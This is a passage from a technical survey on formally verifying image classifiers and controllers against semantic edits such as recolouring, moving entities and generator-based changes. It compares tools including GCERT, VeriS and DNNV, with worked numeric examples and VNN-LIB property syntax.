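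Using two-piece bounds instead of single lines can greatly increase the share of cases proved. Batten and colleagues compared the two on whole-image edits of 50 handwritten digits, using a small convolutional network. The share proved rose from 20 to 48 per cent for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 0 to 32 per cent for shifts. They gained almost nothing on a two-layer network, which they tested only on very small edits, where the curves are almost straight.

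Another remedy is to divide the range of angles into short stretches and verify each one separately, since any of these curves is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Batten and colleagues mostly avoided this because every stretch needs its own run of the verifier. Cohen and colleagues make it faster by calculating single-line bounds for all pixels at once on a graphics processor. They rotated 100 handwritten digits by up to 30 degrees either way. With ten stretches, their method certified 86 of the digits, against 91 for the two-piece bounds. With 60 stretches, it certified 98, which were all the digits the network had classified correctly, and took 0.4 seconds per image. The two-piece method took 28.3 seconds, but the comparison is rough because that figure comes from the 2024 paper and a different machine.

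These successes involve small images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 18 per cent of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network not specially trained for such edits. Changes in perspective are even harder to certify. Durand and colleagues certified 76 per cent of handwritten digits for camera turns of up to 1 degree, 25 per cent for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10. They certified no traffic-sign images for any of six camera motions, although many of those runs timed out. Certification can fail because the network changes its answer or because the bounds are too loose for a proof, and the percentages don't distinguish the two.

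### The gap behind a moved entity

All the results so far concern edits to the whole image. Moving one entity means cutting it out, shifting it and pasting it back. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, do this with proofs in mind. Each entity has its own mask and its own transformation, and the mask moves with the entity. For a single entity, the new image is

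xᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) bᵢ + αᵢ yᵢ

where y is the moved entity, α is the moved mask and b is the background. Because of interpolation, α takes values between 0 and 1 along the outline, which gives soft edges. With several entities, the method pastes them one after another, so that later ones cover earlier ones. It calculates straight-line bounds for each entity's pixels and for its mask, and then bounds the products in the formula.

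Estornell and colleagues tested this on three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Separate transformations are useful for their simulated two-link arm because the upper link rotates, while the lower link rotates and also moves with the end of the upper one. A tester could make a car's shadow move with the car in the same way. Bounding a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels took 4 to 26 seconds, depending on the task.

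The formula needs b, the scene without the entity. A simulator can supply it, but a photograph doesn't record what was behind the entity. In a row of pixels with values (0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9), suppose the dark second pixel is the entity and the rest is a wall. Moving the entity one place to the right sets pixel 3 to 0.2. If pixel 2 keeps its old value, the entity doubles in width. Setting pixel 2 to 0 leaves a black gap in the wall. A value of 0.9, copied from the neighbours, is plausible for a wall, but copying would give the wrong result if a door or a person stood behind the entity.

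Rotating or shrinking an entity also exposes background. Enlarging it does not, but Toledo and colleagues note that it changes pixels around the entity as well as those in it. They call even removing an entity extremely challenging, because the area left behind is so difficult to fill in. For any of these edits, the tester has to extend the editable region to every pixel the entity might cover or uncover, and keep only the remaining pixels fixed.

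A test by Durand and colleagues partly shows how much the choice of fill matters. When a camera turns, part of the new view lies outside the original photograph, and software has to fill it in. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they certified 33 per cent of images with a grey fill, 34 per cent with black and 42 per cent with a mirror image of the nearby content. For turns of up to 5 degrees, they certified between 7 and 9 per cent whichever fill they used. The choice could well matter more when the gap is in the middle of the picture, where the object of interest usually is, than at the edge, as in this test.

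A generative model can fill the uncovered pixels convincingly, but a proof then covers only the background it generated. A more cautious option is to let each uncovered pixel take any value in a range. The proof then holds whatever was behind the entity, as long as the true values lie in that range. This adds one parameter for every uncovered pixel and colour channel, and carries the same risk of speckle as independent weights along the mask's edge. When the camera is fixed, a second photograph taken without the entity shows the actual background.

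A three-dimensional model of the scene could also supply the missing background, if the views used to build it showed that background. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) presents a method for computing guaranteed bounds on images drawn from such a model as the camera's position varies. The method works on scenes made of more than 750,000 small coloured blobs, but the paper leaves changes to the scene itself for later work.

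### Choosing a good set

An input set may contain images that could never occur. These images make a proof harder to obtain, though still valid, and make violations less informative. For example, if a classifier fails only on a bright pink face, engineers learn little about how it will classify photos of real people.

It helps to look at the most extreme images in the set before running any tool, because a random sample of hair colours will mostly show moderate tints, whereas a falsifier may well end up at the highest permitted intensity with the most extreme colour. For the recolouring formula, these images are easy to list, since each has A at its cap and a colour at a corner of the permitted range. Geometric edits also need checking inside the range, because a pixel can reach its brightest or darkest value in the middle, as the three-pixel row does at v = 1.

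A worse mistake is to include images on which the correct answer changes, because a network could then satisfy the property only by giving wrong answers. Recolouring a car should not affect whether a driving network stops, but recolouring a traffic light from red to green should. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 when rotated by 10 degrees but becomes a 9 when rotated by 180. Moving a pedestrian along the pavement need not change the correct steering angle, but moving them into the road does.

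The answer also depends on what the network is for. Turning brown hair grey should not change a gender classifier's output, but it could reasonably change an age estimator's. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that a tester would not normally include the lighting setting that turns every pixel black, because nobody could label the result.

Sometimes the postcondition needs adjusting instead of the set. If the car ahead moves slightly to one side, a good driving network may reasonably steer a little differently. Toledo and colleagues allow for this with a postcondition that requires a steering angle within a stated range instead of exactly the same angle. Labels don't allow a similar tolerance, so the tester has to end the range of edits before the correct label becomes doubtful. The tester can find that point simply by showing people the most extreme edited images and asking them for the label.

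## Changing style or shape with a generative model

Formulas can recolour, relight or move an entity, but nobody can write one for a new hairstyle. When straight hair becomes curly, some hair pixels become ear or background, some background pixels become hair, and the light and shade on the strands change. Each pixel's new value depends on the whole head, not just on its old value and a few settings. The same problem arises when a saloon car becomes a lorry or closed eyes open. To check a network's robustness to such changes, researchers use generative models that learn the changes from photographs.

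### From a short vector to a set of images

A *generator* G is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the *latent vector* z, into an image. For small colour photographs of faces, z might have 32 numbers and the image 12,288. After training on many faces, the generator should turn most latent vectors into plausible faces, and a small step in z should usually change the face slightly.

A tester first looks for a latent vector z₀ for which the generator's output G(z₀) resembles the seed image. The input set is then every image G(z) for z in a line segment or box near z₀, and the property to check is that the tested network gives the same answer for all of them.

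Suppose a column of four pixels shows dark hair (0.2) above a light neck (0.8), and a generator with one latent number t, from 0 to 2, makes the hair longer:

G(t) = (0.2, 0.8 − 0.6 min(t, 1), 0.8 − 0.6 max(t − 1, 0), 0.8)

The hair covers one pixel at t = 0, two at t = 1 and three at t = 2. Pixels 2 and 3 both range from 0.2 to 0.8, but not independently, because the hair reaches pixel 3 only after it has covered pixel 2. Separate limits on each pixel would also allow (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8), where a patch of hair is separated from the rest by a gap.

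### How GCERT finds its directions

In an ordinary generator, one step in z tends to change several features at once. A step that turns a person's head might also change their apparent gender. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCERT, which looks for directions in z that change only one feature.

GCERT starts from the *Jacobian* J, a table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent number. A small step Δz changes the image by about JΔz, whose squared size is ΔzᵀJᵀJΔz. GCERT splits the matrix JᵀJ into a simpler matrix, which captures the main changes, and a remainder that it treats as noise. Singular value decomposition then extracts perpendicular directions from the simpler matrix, some of which alter the image while the rest have almost no effect.

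The method found about 35 useful directions for face photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, but only two to four for CIFAR-10's much smaller pictures. A person has to look at the resulting images to learn what each direction changes, such as closing the eyes. Even though the directions are perpendicular, one could still combine changes that people consider separate, such as lengthening the hair and aging the face.

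To edit one region, such as the eyes, GCERT calculates one Jacobian for the region and another for everything else. It takes a direction that changes the region and keeps only the part that doesn't change the other pixels. For example, suppose an eye pixel equals z₁ + z₂ and a background pixel equals z₂. The direction (1, 1) changes the eye most but also changes the background, so GCERT would use (1, 0), which changes only the eye.

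However, the Jacobian describes the generator only near the starting point. If the background pixel were z₂ + max(z₁ − 0.2, 0), its Jacobian at z₁ = 0 would be the same and GCERT would choose the same direction. Moving z₁ to 0.4 would then brighten the background by 0.2. GCERT's local edits therefore keep the rest of the picture roughly constant but don't guarantee that it stays fixed.

### Keeping the set exact

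GCERT also retrains the generator to prevent abrupt jumps. It repeatedly picks two latent vectors and a point between them, and adds a penalty that keeps the image at that point close to a weighted average of the two end images. On its own, this penalty would favour double exposures, such as an open eye overlaid on a closed one, so Yuan and colleagues keep the original training objective, which favours realistic images.

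Each edit is now a line segment in the latent space. If the generator uses only straight-line operations and *ReLUs*, which replace negative numbers with zero, it turns the segment into a chain of straight pieces, like the two that meet at t = 1 in the hair example. If the tested network also uses only these operations, GCERT can pass the chain through it without approximation. For a fixed number of layers, the running time grows polynomially with the width of the network, whereas exact methods for larger regions can take exponential time. This advantage depends on changing one thing at a time, because a box of latent vectors doesn't reduce to a single chain.

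Most generators end with a curved function that keeps pixel values in range. Yuan and colleagues replaced this function with ReLUs in their generators for digits and for faces of 64 by 64 pixels. They demonstrated finer edits on faces of 256 by 256 pixels with a larger generator, but said that the certification tools of the time could not handle images of that size.

The GCERT paper also compares GCERT with DeepG, an earlier tool that uses geometric formulas to calculate limits on the pixel values of rotated and shifted images. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, the average range per pixel was 0.075 for GCERT and 0.120 for DeepG. However, DeepG's limits contain every true rotation, while GCERT's contain the generator's imitations of rotations. In 10,000 checks, the imitated edits never went beyond the intended amount of rotation, shift, scaling or shear. This is good evidence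 that the set contains no excessive edits, but it doesn't show that the set includes every true rotation.

### The face-recognition experiment

Yuan and colleagues used GCERT on a network that takes two face photographs and estimates the probability that they show the same person. They chose 100 pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For each pair, they edited one photograph and calculated what share of the edits left the yes-or-no answer unchanged.

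The lower bound counts only the pieces of the chain on which the network's answer stays the same for every image, while the upper bound also counts pieces on which it stays the same for at least one image. Suppose that in the hair example the answer stays the same while pixels 2 and 3 add up to more than 0.7. Their sum is 1.6 − 0.6t, so the answer changes at t = 1.5 and the true share is 75 per cent. The answer stays the same throughout the first piece but only in part of the second, so the lower bound is 50 per cent and the upper bound is 100 per cent. Cutting the second piece at t = 1.5 would make both bounds exact.

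| Edit | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the face | 97.6% | 100% |
| Changing hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Opening or closing the eyes, or adding glasses | 60.3% | 69.7% |
| Changing the size of the nose | 90.3% | 95.2% |

At least 30 per cent of the eye edits changed the answer, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to recognise people who blink or wear glasses. The hair edit changed only the colour, so the experiment doesn't test new hairstyles. The table also gives its results as shares of edits, so it doesn't show how many pairs kept the same answer under every edit.

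These shares depend on how far each edit goes. A segment that ends with fully closed eyes contains more extreme images than one that ends with a squint, so the share could be lower for eyes than for noses partly because the eye edit is stronger. In another experiment with a larger face-recognition network, Yuan and colleagues compared edits by the average change in the pixels they altered. Edits to parts of the face still had a major effect, while rotations, shifts and similar edits had little.

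### Verification without the decoder

Placing a generator in front of a network gives the verifier many more layers to analyse, and generators that produce better pictures tend to be larger. Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid most of this extra analysis in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (CVPR 2023). A *latent variable model* (LVM) has an *encoder*, which turns an image into a latent vector, and a *decoder*, which turns the vector back into an image and so acts as a generator.

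Hanspal and Lomuscio split the tested network in two. The early layers turn an image into a list of features, and the later layers turn those features into an answer. Between them, they attach an *encoding head*, a small network that converts features into a latent vector of the same length. The head is invertible, so each latent vector corresponds to exactly one list of features. A verifier can convert a set of latent vectors back into features and check only the later layers. The decoder helps to train the model and turns counterexamples into pictures, but the verifier doesn't have to analyse it.

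The latent set can join the vectors of two photographs, such as two poses of one object. It can instead vary one number that the model has learned to associate with an attribute, or include every vector within a small distance of the seed image's vector. For a "head flip" edit and a gender classifier with about 6,000 ReLUs, verification of 100 joining paths gave these results:

| Method | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Average time per proof |
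|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest decoder | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| Largest decoder | 0 | 42 | 58 | no proofs |
| Encoding head, four versions | 88–99 | 1–12 | 0 | 0.4–2.7 s |

The method is clearly faster and also worked on much deeper networks, including ResNet-18. Its higher number of proofs is harder to interpret, because a property defined with an encoding head concerns lists of features rather than images generated by a decoder. Some of these lists may correspond to no real image, and the tested network's early layers help define which lists are included. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that these layers act as part of an encoder, and that if different images receive the same latent vector, the network must treat them identically.

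Decoded counterexamples need checking too, because the decoder doesn't exactly reverse the encoder. On CelebA, only 34 per cent of the decoded images made the full network fail. A short gradient search from each spurious one raised that share to 100 per cent. The method may also require retraining the network under test. When every latent number varied at once, it proved fewer than 10 per cent of cases, even at a distance of only 0.01.

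### Which newer methods change one entity

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 still edits the whole image. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds latent sets for vehicle-control networks and checks their robustness to changes in brightness and motion blur. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) adds random noise to the latent vector and derives a statistical guarantee.

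A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition comes closer to the entity level. Ladner and colleagues describe a generator that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, followed by a network that estimates the distance from the picture. One input sets the distance and four others control the surroundings, so the surroundings can change along with the vehicle. A verification tool must prove that the estimate stays near the requested distance. The benchmark tests the generator instead of a separate driving network.

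Text can also specify a change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single descriptive word and certifies how far an image can move from one description towards the other without changing the prediction. According to the paper, if the prompts differ in anything else, the edit can affect other features too. Even well-matched prompts restrict only the edit's meaning, not which pixels it alters.

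The experiments in *Abstract Rendering* move only the camera. For a full circle of the camera around a model aeroplane, the method proved that a classifier gave the right label in 74.5 per cent of small viewing intervals, while sampling found no errors in 96.0 per cent. The calculation took 19 hours. Changing one object in a rendered scene would suit an entity-level check better, since the renderer can fill in the background.

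*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) is the newer method closest to the 2023 proposal, and it produces tests but no proofs. It uses a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in many steps. In one study, the requirement was that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. The software replaced the vehicle in front, looked for features that the failures had in common, and then varied only those features.

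Changing only the vehicle's colour caused failures, and blue, green and teal did so consistently. Among vehicle types, trucks appeared in the most failures. Toledo and colleagues had argued for this kind of vehicle-colour test but had not run one. Mozumder and colleagues assume that the requirement's conditions still hold after each edit, but if the diffusion model draws the new truck further away or in another lane, accelerating may no longer be a mistake.

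### Pasting the generated entity into the photograph

A mask can hold the rest of the photograph fixed whatever the generator does. The tester takes pixels inside the region from the generated image and all other pixels from the seed image:

xᵢ = mᵢ G(z)ᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) x₀ᵢ

Here mᵢ is the mask's value at pixel i. Since the mask and the seed image are fixed, the formula is linear in the generated image, so GCERT's chain is still made of straight pieces. The encoding-head method can't use this fix because its verifier starts from features and never handles pixels.

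Compositing creates a seam where the two images differ. In Hanspal and Lomuscio's experiments, the typical error per pixel in reconstructed images was between 0.02 and 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 3 to 29 brightness steps out of 255. Errors this large can also make the pasted region look wrong before any edit. A network might change its label because of blurry hair, so the tester should first run the network on the composite made from z₀.

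The formula can instead add only the change that the generator makes:

xᵢ = x₀ᵢ + mᵢ (G(z)ᵢ − G(z₀)ᵢ)

At z = z₀, this gives exactly the seed image. But it also carries over details that the generator failed to reproduce. For example, if the seed image has a dark strand of hair that is missing from G(z₀), the strand stays in the edited image even after the hair around it has been changed to neck. Some pixel values may also need clipping.

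An entity can also extend beyond its mask. Suppose the mask in the four-pixel example covers only the first two pixels. Between t = 1 and t = 2, the hair should spread into pixel 3, but the composite takes that pixel from the photograph, so every t in this range gives the same image, (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8). A proof for t up to 2 would appear to cover long hair but would only include hair up to two pixels long.

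A larger mask leaves room for growth, but the generator must then match the background around the entity. If the mask instead changes shape with the entity, the formula multiplies two changing quantities, which loosens the bounds, as it does for moved entities.

Shadows and reflections cause a similar difficulty. A lorry pasted over a saloon car keeps the saloon's shadow unless the mask includes the road beneath it. But including the road lets the generator redraw the lane markings, which could change the correct steering angle. Yuan and colleagues therefore left such edits out of their driving experiment and tested only rain and fog.

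### What a proof covers

A proof about composited images covers exactly the images that the given generator, mask and latent set can produce. It can show that a network is robust to new hairstyles only if those images include the hairstyles that matter.

The main objection to generative models is that they may not be able to produce the change being tested. Yuan and colleagues trained generators on artificial images of rectangles and found that they could produce only the kinds of variation present in the training images, and only up to the largest amount shown. A face generator trained on few people with braids may draw braids badly or not at all. Hanspal and Lomuscio point out a worse problem, which is that verification may wrongly suggest that the network is insensitive to a change the decoder can't draw. The generated images would hardly differ, so the proof would be easy to obtain but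 would show little about how the network handles the real change.

Yuan and colleagues reply that no verification tool guarantees anything about changes outside its specification, and that users can add missing changes to the training data, often with only a few dozen images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that a successful proof still establishes robustness for a large class of inputs, while a failure may reveal where the generator needs more data. Toledo and colleagues' research group makes a related argument on its page *Verification and Validation of Machine-Learned Models*, that tools waste effort on irrelevant images and report false violations when they ignore which inputs are realistic.

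The reply is a convincing reason to prefer generated edits to pixel noise for this purpose. Pixel changes within a norm ball of the usual size can't produce a new hairstyle, so even an incomplete set of generated hairstyles is closer to the change in question. But while we can check whether a photograph lies inside a norm ball by subtracting two images, we can't tell by inspection whether a generator could have produced it.

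Real photographs can give a rough measure of what the set is missing. For changes of pose, Hanspal and Lomuscio encoded images at intermediate angles and measured how far the encodings lay from the path between the two extremes. The distances were mostly small for trained models and larger for an untrained one. A similar check for hairstyles would need photographs of the same people with different hair, none of them used in training. It could only estimate the set's coverage.

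## Writing the change as layers in front of the network

Recolouring formulas, geometric edits and generators produce sets of images in which many pixels change together. Most verifiers can't take such a set as a precondition, because they accept only a lower and an upper limit for each input. For the four-pixel image recoloured earlier, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), such limits can't encode the fact that pixel 2 always stays brighter than pixel 1.

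The usual way round this is to move the edit out of the precondition and into the network. A prefix network P turns the edit's parameters p into an edited image, which the tested network N then processes. The combined network is N∘P, meaning "first P, then N", and the property becomes

for all p in Δ: label of N(P(p)) = label of N(x₀)

The tool now needs limits only on the parameters. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, N has 150,528 inputs, but N∘P has five if the parameters are four ink amounts and an intensity. The pixels can't vary independently, because P calculates all of them from the same five numbers. The seed image and the mask are constants inside P, so every photograph needs its own prefix.

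P produces exactly the images in the input set, so proving the property for N∘P also proves it for N on that set. Any p that breaks the property gives a counterexample image, P(p).

### From colour shifts to VeriS

In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) credit the idea of extra layers to several earlier papers, including OccRob (2023), which applies it to occlusions, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2018 work on lighting changes.

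Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, built a general tool called Semantify-NN. Its "semantic perturbation layers" cover hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. For colour and lighting, they consist of ReLUs and weighted sums, which existing verifiers can already handle. For example, a change in brightness or contrast has to clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, and two ReLUs do this exactly:

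min(max(v, 0), 1) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1)

A value of 1.2 becomes 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. Hue takes more ReLUs because each colour component rises and falls as the hue h moves round the colour wheel. On a scale from 0 to 6, a fully saturated colour's red component stays at 1 until h = 1, falls to 0 at h = 2, stays there until h = 4 and returns to 1 at h = 5. One ReLU for each bend gives

red = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

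Mohapatra and colleagues calculated the largest hue shift for which a verifier could still rule out a randomly chosen wrong label. For a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the verifier certified an average shift of 1.7 degrees when each pixel had separate limits. Adding the layers raised this to 21 degrees, and also dividing the range into parts raised it to 58. A search found violations at an average of 87 degrees, so the certified shift was within a factor of two of the true limit. Across hue, saturation and lightness, the verifier certified shifts about 8 to 47 times as large with the layers alone as with separate pixel limits.

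Rotation was much harder to certify. On another CIFAR-10 network, the layers alone certified only 0.006 degrees of rotation, because an original pixel affects a given position in the rotated image only within a narrow range of angles. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that if a verifier using straight-line bounds certifies a set of images in a single pass, it must also certify every weighted average of those images. Averaging images of an entity at different angles or positions produces a double exposure, which a network might reasonably label differently. This limit doesn't matter in the four-pixel example, because the average of two permitted recolourings is also a permitted recolouring.

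Toledo and colleagues used the prefix for entity-level edits in 2023. Their colour prefix takes the ink amounts C, M, Y and K and the intensity A. They saved the network in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and wrote the property in a language called DNNP. DNNF, a tool that runs several falsifiers on the same problem, could then search for violations of the property.

Brückner and Lomuscio used a prefix for blurring and sharpening. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and a table called a *kernel* lists the weights. Their parameter z runs from 0 (no blur) to 1 (full blur). For a small diagonal camera shake, the pixel's own weight falls from 1 to 1/3 as z increases, while the weights of two diagonal neighbours rise from 0 to 1/3. All the weights change linearly with z, so the edit fits in one layer.

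With the smallest kernel and a full-strength box blur, they proved robustness in 44 of 45 cases for handwritten-digit networks and 32 of 50 for ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters. An older method that gives each pixel its own range proved none of 197 cases across four groups of networks. However, it tries to prove robustness to every kernel of the given size with weights between 0 and 1, which is much harder than proving it for one kind of blur.

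### What VeriS adds

VeriS applies prefixes to sound recordings and heart signals as well as images. Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, presented it at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026. For filters and blurs, the prefix is

P(z) = x₀ + z (f − x₀)

where f is the fully filtered input. For example, one echo filter turns the signal (1, 2, 3, 4) into (1, 2.5, 4, 3), so the prefix outputs (1, 2 + 0.5z, 3 + z, 4 − z). This is a single *affine* layer, which means that it computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants.

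Time-warping, which stretches some parts of a signal and squeezes others, needs more layers. Each position takes its value from a point that moves with z, and the prefix interpolates between the nearest original values. The weight of an original value at distance k from that point is

ψ(k) = max(0, 1 − |k|)

The same weights describe sliding an entity sideways. When the row (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) slides right by v pixels, the value at the third position is 0.3ψ(v) + 0.9ψ(v − 1) + 0.1ψ(v − 2). At v = 0.5 this gives the correct value, 0.15 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.6. The formula reproduces the curve exactly, including its sharp corner at v = 1, although a verifier may need approximations to analyse the layers.

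Duong and colleagues make two changes to help the verifier. They merge separate multiplications and additions into single affine layers, and they replace the absolute value with ReLUs:

|k| = ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k)

so that ψ(k) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(k) − ReLU(−k)). The function stays the same, but verifiers have better-developed bounds for ReLU than for absolute values.

With these changes, the verifier NeuralSAT solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems (78 per cent) within 60 seconds each, or 30 for filters and blurs. The paper's tables add up to 3,529 proofs and 760 violations, both of which count as solved. For motion-blurred images, NeuralSAT proved 1,099 of 1,620 properties and found violations of 456. It solved 947 of the 1,944 time-warping problems with the two changes and none without them. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

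Separate limits for each input again produced no proofs on the 3,564 filter and blur problems, compared with 2,582 for VeriS. They did produce thousands of apparent violations, but on inputs that the chosen filter couldn't generate. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that the limits they used may not have been the tightest possible.

The time-warping prefix can become very large. A sound clip of 4,000 values has 16 million pairs of positions. Calculating ψ takes three ReLUs per pair, and these make up nearly all of the combined network's 48 million neurons. The same construction would need 2.5 billion weights for one colour channel of a 224 by 224 photograph. But if an entity moves by only a few pixels, a tester can leave out pairs of positions that are too far apart to matter.

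All of VeriS's perturbations act on the whole input, so none of its experiments is an entity-level check. For blurs, confining the edit to a region is simple:

xᵢ = x₀ᵢ + z mᵢ (fᵢ − x₀ᵢ)

The mask value mᵢ is constant, so the prefix is still one affine layer. With a 0-or-1 mask, pixels outside the region keep their original values. Blurred pixels near the outline include some of the background, as they would if the camera were out of focus.

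### Removing the product from recolouring

The 2023 colour prefix suits falsifiers better than verifiers. If the mixing follows the simplest formula, the red value of a pixel in the region is

x = (1 − A) x₀ + A (1 − C)(1 − K)

The last term multiplies three parameters, but many verifiers handle only affine layers and ReLUs. Choosing the target's red value t directly, instead of through the inks, still leaves the product At.

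The earlier substitution removes the product by treating it as a parameter, here called u. The prefix then computes

xᵢ = x₀ᵢ − A x₀ᵢ + u, for i in R

This is a single affine layer, with the condition 0 ≤ u ≤ A. The set of images stays the same. When A is above 0, each permitted u corresponds to one colour, t = u/A. When A is 0, u must also be 0 and the result is the seed image. A colour photograph needs one u each for red, green and blue, so with A the prefix has four inputs and one layer.

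A restricted palette stays linear if it is a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces such as a box or a pyramid. Each face corresponds to a condition of the form a·t ≤ b, where t now stands for the red, green and blue values together. Multiplying both sides by A gives a·u ≤ bA, which is also linear. For skin tones on the straight line between two colours t₁ and t₂, the prefix needs only two inputs, A and v:

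u = A t₁ + v (t₂ − t₁), with 0 ≤ v ≤ A

The same approach works for ranges of ink. Let q stand for A(1 − K), and suppose that K runs from K₁ to K₂ and C from C₁ to C₂. The conditions for red are

A(1 − K₂) ≤ q ≤ A(1 − K₁)

q(1 − C₂) ≤ u ≤ q(1 − C₁)

Both lines are linear in A, q and u, and magenta and yellow give similar conditions for green and blue. If all four inks can vary freely, as they could for hair in the 2023 study, the conditions reduce to 0 ≤ u ≤ A for each colour. A tester can therefore restate the hair property in a form that suits verifiers, and the face property too if each ink has its own range.

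### Intervals compared with merged layers

Removing the product doesn't help if the verifier then reduces the prefix's output to a separate range for each pixel. Suppose that the network keeps its label as long as the score s = x₂ − x₁ − 0.05 is positive. For the four-pixel image, the prefix computes

x₁ = 0.2 − 0.2A + u

x₂ = 0.4 − 0.4A + u

where A and u both lie between 0 and 0.5. Taking the extremes of each term puts x₁ between 0.1 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.9. The lower bound on the score is then 0.2 − 0.7 − 0.05 = −0.55, which proves nothing. Using the condition u ≤ A lowers the upper limit on x₁ to 0.6, but the bound on the score is still −0.45.

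The calculation fails because it combines the darkest possible pixel 2, which requires u = 0, with the brightest possible pixel 1, which requires u = 0.5. Merging the layers avoids this by substituting the prefix's formulas into the score before taking any limits:

s = (0.4 − 0.4A + u) − (0.2 − 0.2A + u) − 0.05 = 0.15 − 0.2A

The u terms cancel. Since A is at most 0.5, the score is at least 0.05, which proves that the label never changes.

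Any two neighbouring affine layers merge in the same way. If the prefix computes Wp + b and the tested network's first layer computes Vx + c, the merged layer computes

(VW)p + (Vb + c)

Merging has to stop at the first ReLU, so in a deep network it tightens the bounds at the start but doesn't guarantee a proof. Some verifiers carry linear expressions through the network instead of plain ranges, which lets them account for the cancellation without merging.

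Tools that accept only intervals also can't express the condition u ≤ A, because it ties two inputs together. A tester can drop it and let A and u vary independently. The input set then includes images that no permitted recolouring produces, such as (0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8), which comes from A = 0 and u = 0.5. A proof for this larger set still covers every permitted recolouring, but a violation may be spurious. The proof above still works because the score doesn't depend on u.

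It is also possible to keep the exact set by adding one ReLU per colour. Give the prefix a new input r between 0 and 0.5, and let it calculate

u = A − ReLU(A − r)

This is the smaller of A and r, so u always lies between 0 and A. Setting r = u reaches every permitted value. A and r now need only ordinary intervals. The extra ReLU may loosen a verifier's bounds slightly, so the larger set is worth trying first.

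### File formats and supported operations

An ONNX file stores the network, and a separate file contains the property. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) introduced DNNP, a property language based on Python. A DNNP property can load a photograph, set limits on the parameters and require that the highest-scoring class stays the same. The DNNV tool translates the network and property into the formats of 13 verifiers.

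In 2021, a verifier could not necessarily read a network stored in ONNX. DNNV supported 31 ONNX operations, while the verifiers Marabou and VeriNet supported 12 each. DNNV rewrites some operations that a verifier doesn't support. For example, it can merge batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers, into a neighbouring affine layer. DNNV's conversions raised the number of workable pairings of verifier and benchmark from 68 to 166 out of 223. Only two of the 19 benchmarks had preconditions that intervals couldn't express, so few developers had much reason to support other kinds of precondition.

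DNNV can also add layers after the network. If a verifier checks only whether a label stays the same, these layers turn another kind of postcondition into that form. *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks* (Shriver, 2022) develops the general approach of rewriting an unsupported problem into supported ones and converting their results into an answer to the original question.

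*Vehicle* (2022) points out that DNNP is awkward to use from other languages, such as C++, because it depends on Python. The annual verification competition instead uses VNN-LIB, which lists assertions about a network's inputs and outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises VNN-LIB and ONNX for referring to only one network at a time. This limit doesn't affect the usual entity-level check, because N∘P is a single network and the seed image's label is a constant.

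Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe a new version with a precise grammar, named inputs and number types. The lack of a formal grammar in the first version had led tools to adopt incompatible variants. In the new notation, the main part of the four-pixel property could look like this:

```
(declare-network recoloured
  (declare-input P float32 [2])
  (declare-output S float32 [1]))
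(assert (>= P[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= P[0] 0.5))
(assert (>= P[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= P[1] P[0]))
(assert (<= S[0] 0.0))
```

P[0] is A, P[1] is u and S[0] is the score. The fourth assertion encodes u ≤ A directly, although a verifier built for intervals may reject it. The last assertion describes a violation because the tool looks for inputs that satisfy every assertion. "Unsat" therefore means that the property holds, and "sat" means that the tool has found a counterexample.

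Roy and colleagues object to merging ONNX models before verification because the file being tested is then no longer the one people deploy. Their objection also applies to prefixes. VNN-LIB 2.0 can declare several networks in one query, so a tester could keep P and N in separate files and require each input of N to equal the matching output of P. But that takes 150,528 equations for a 224 by 224 photograph, and a verifier would have to use them efficiently to match the speed of a merged network. For now, merging is more practical, provided the tester keeps the original file to check the results.

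The best form for the prefix depends on the tool:

| | Verifier | Falsifier | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the prefix | Usually affine layers and ReLU | Differentiable functions | Any program that outputs an image |
| Inputs for recolouring | A and u | C, M, Y, K and A | Any colour settings |
| Files | ONNX with VNN-LIB, or with DNNP through DNNV | ONNX with DNNP through DNNF | No special format |

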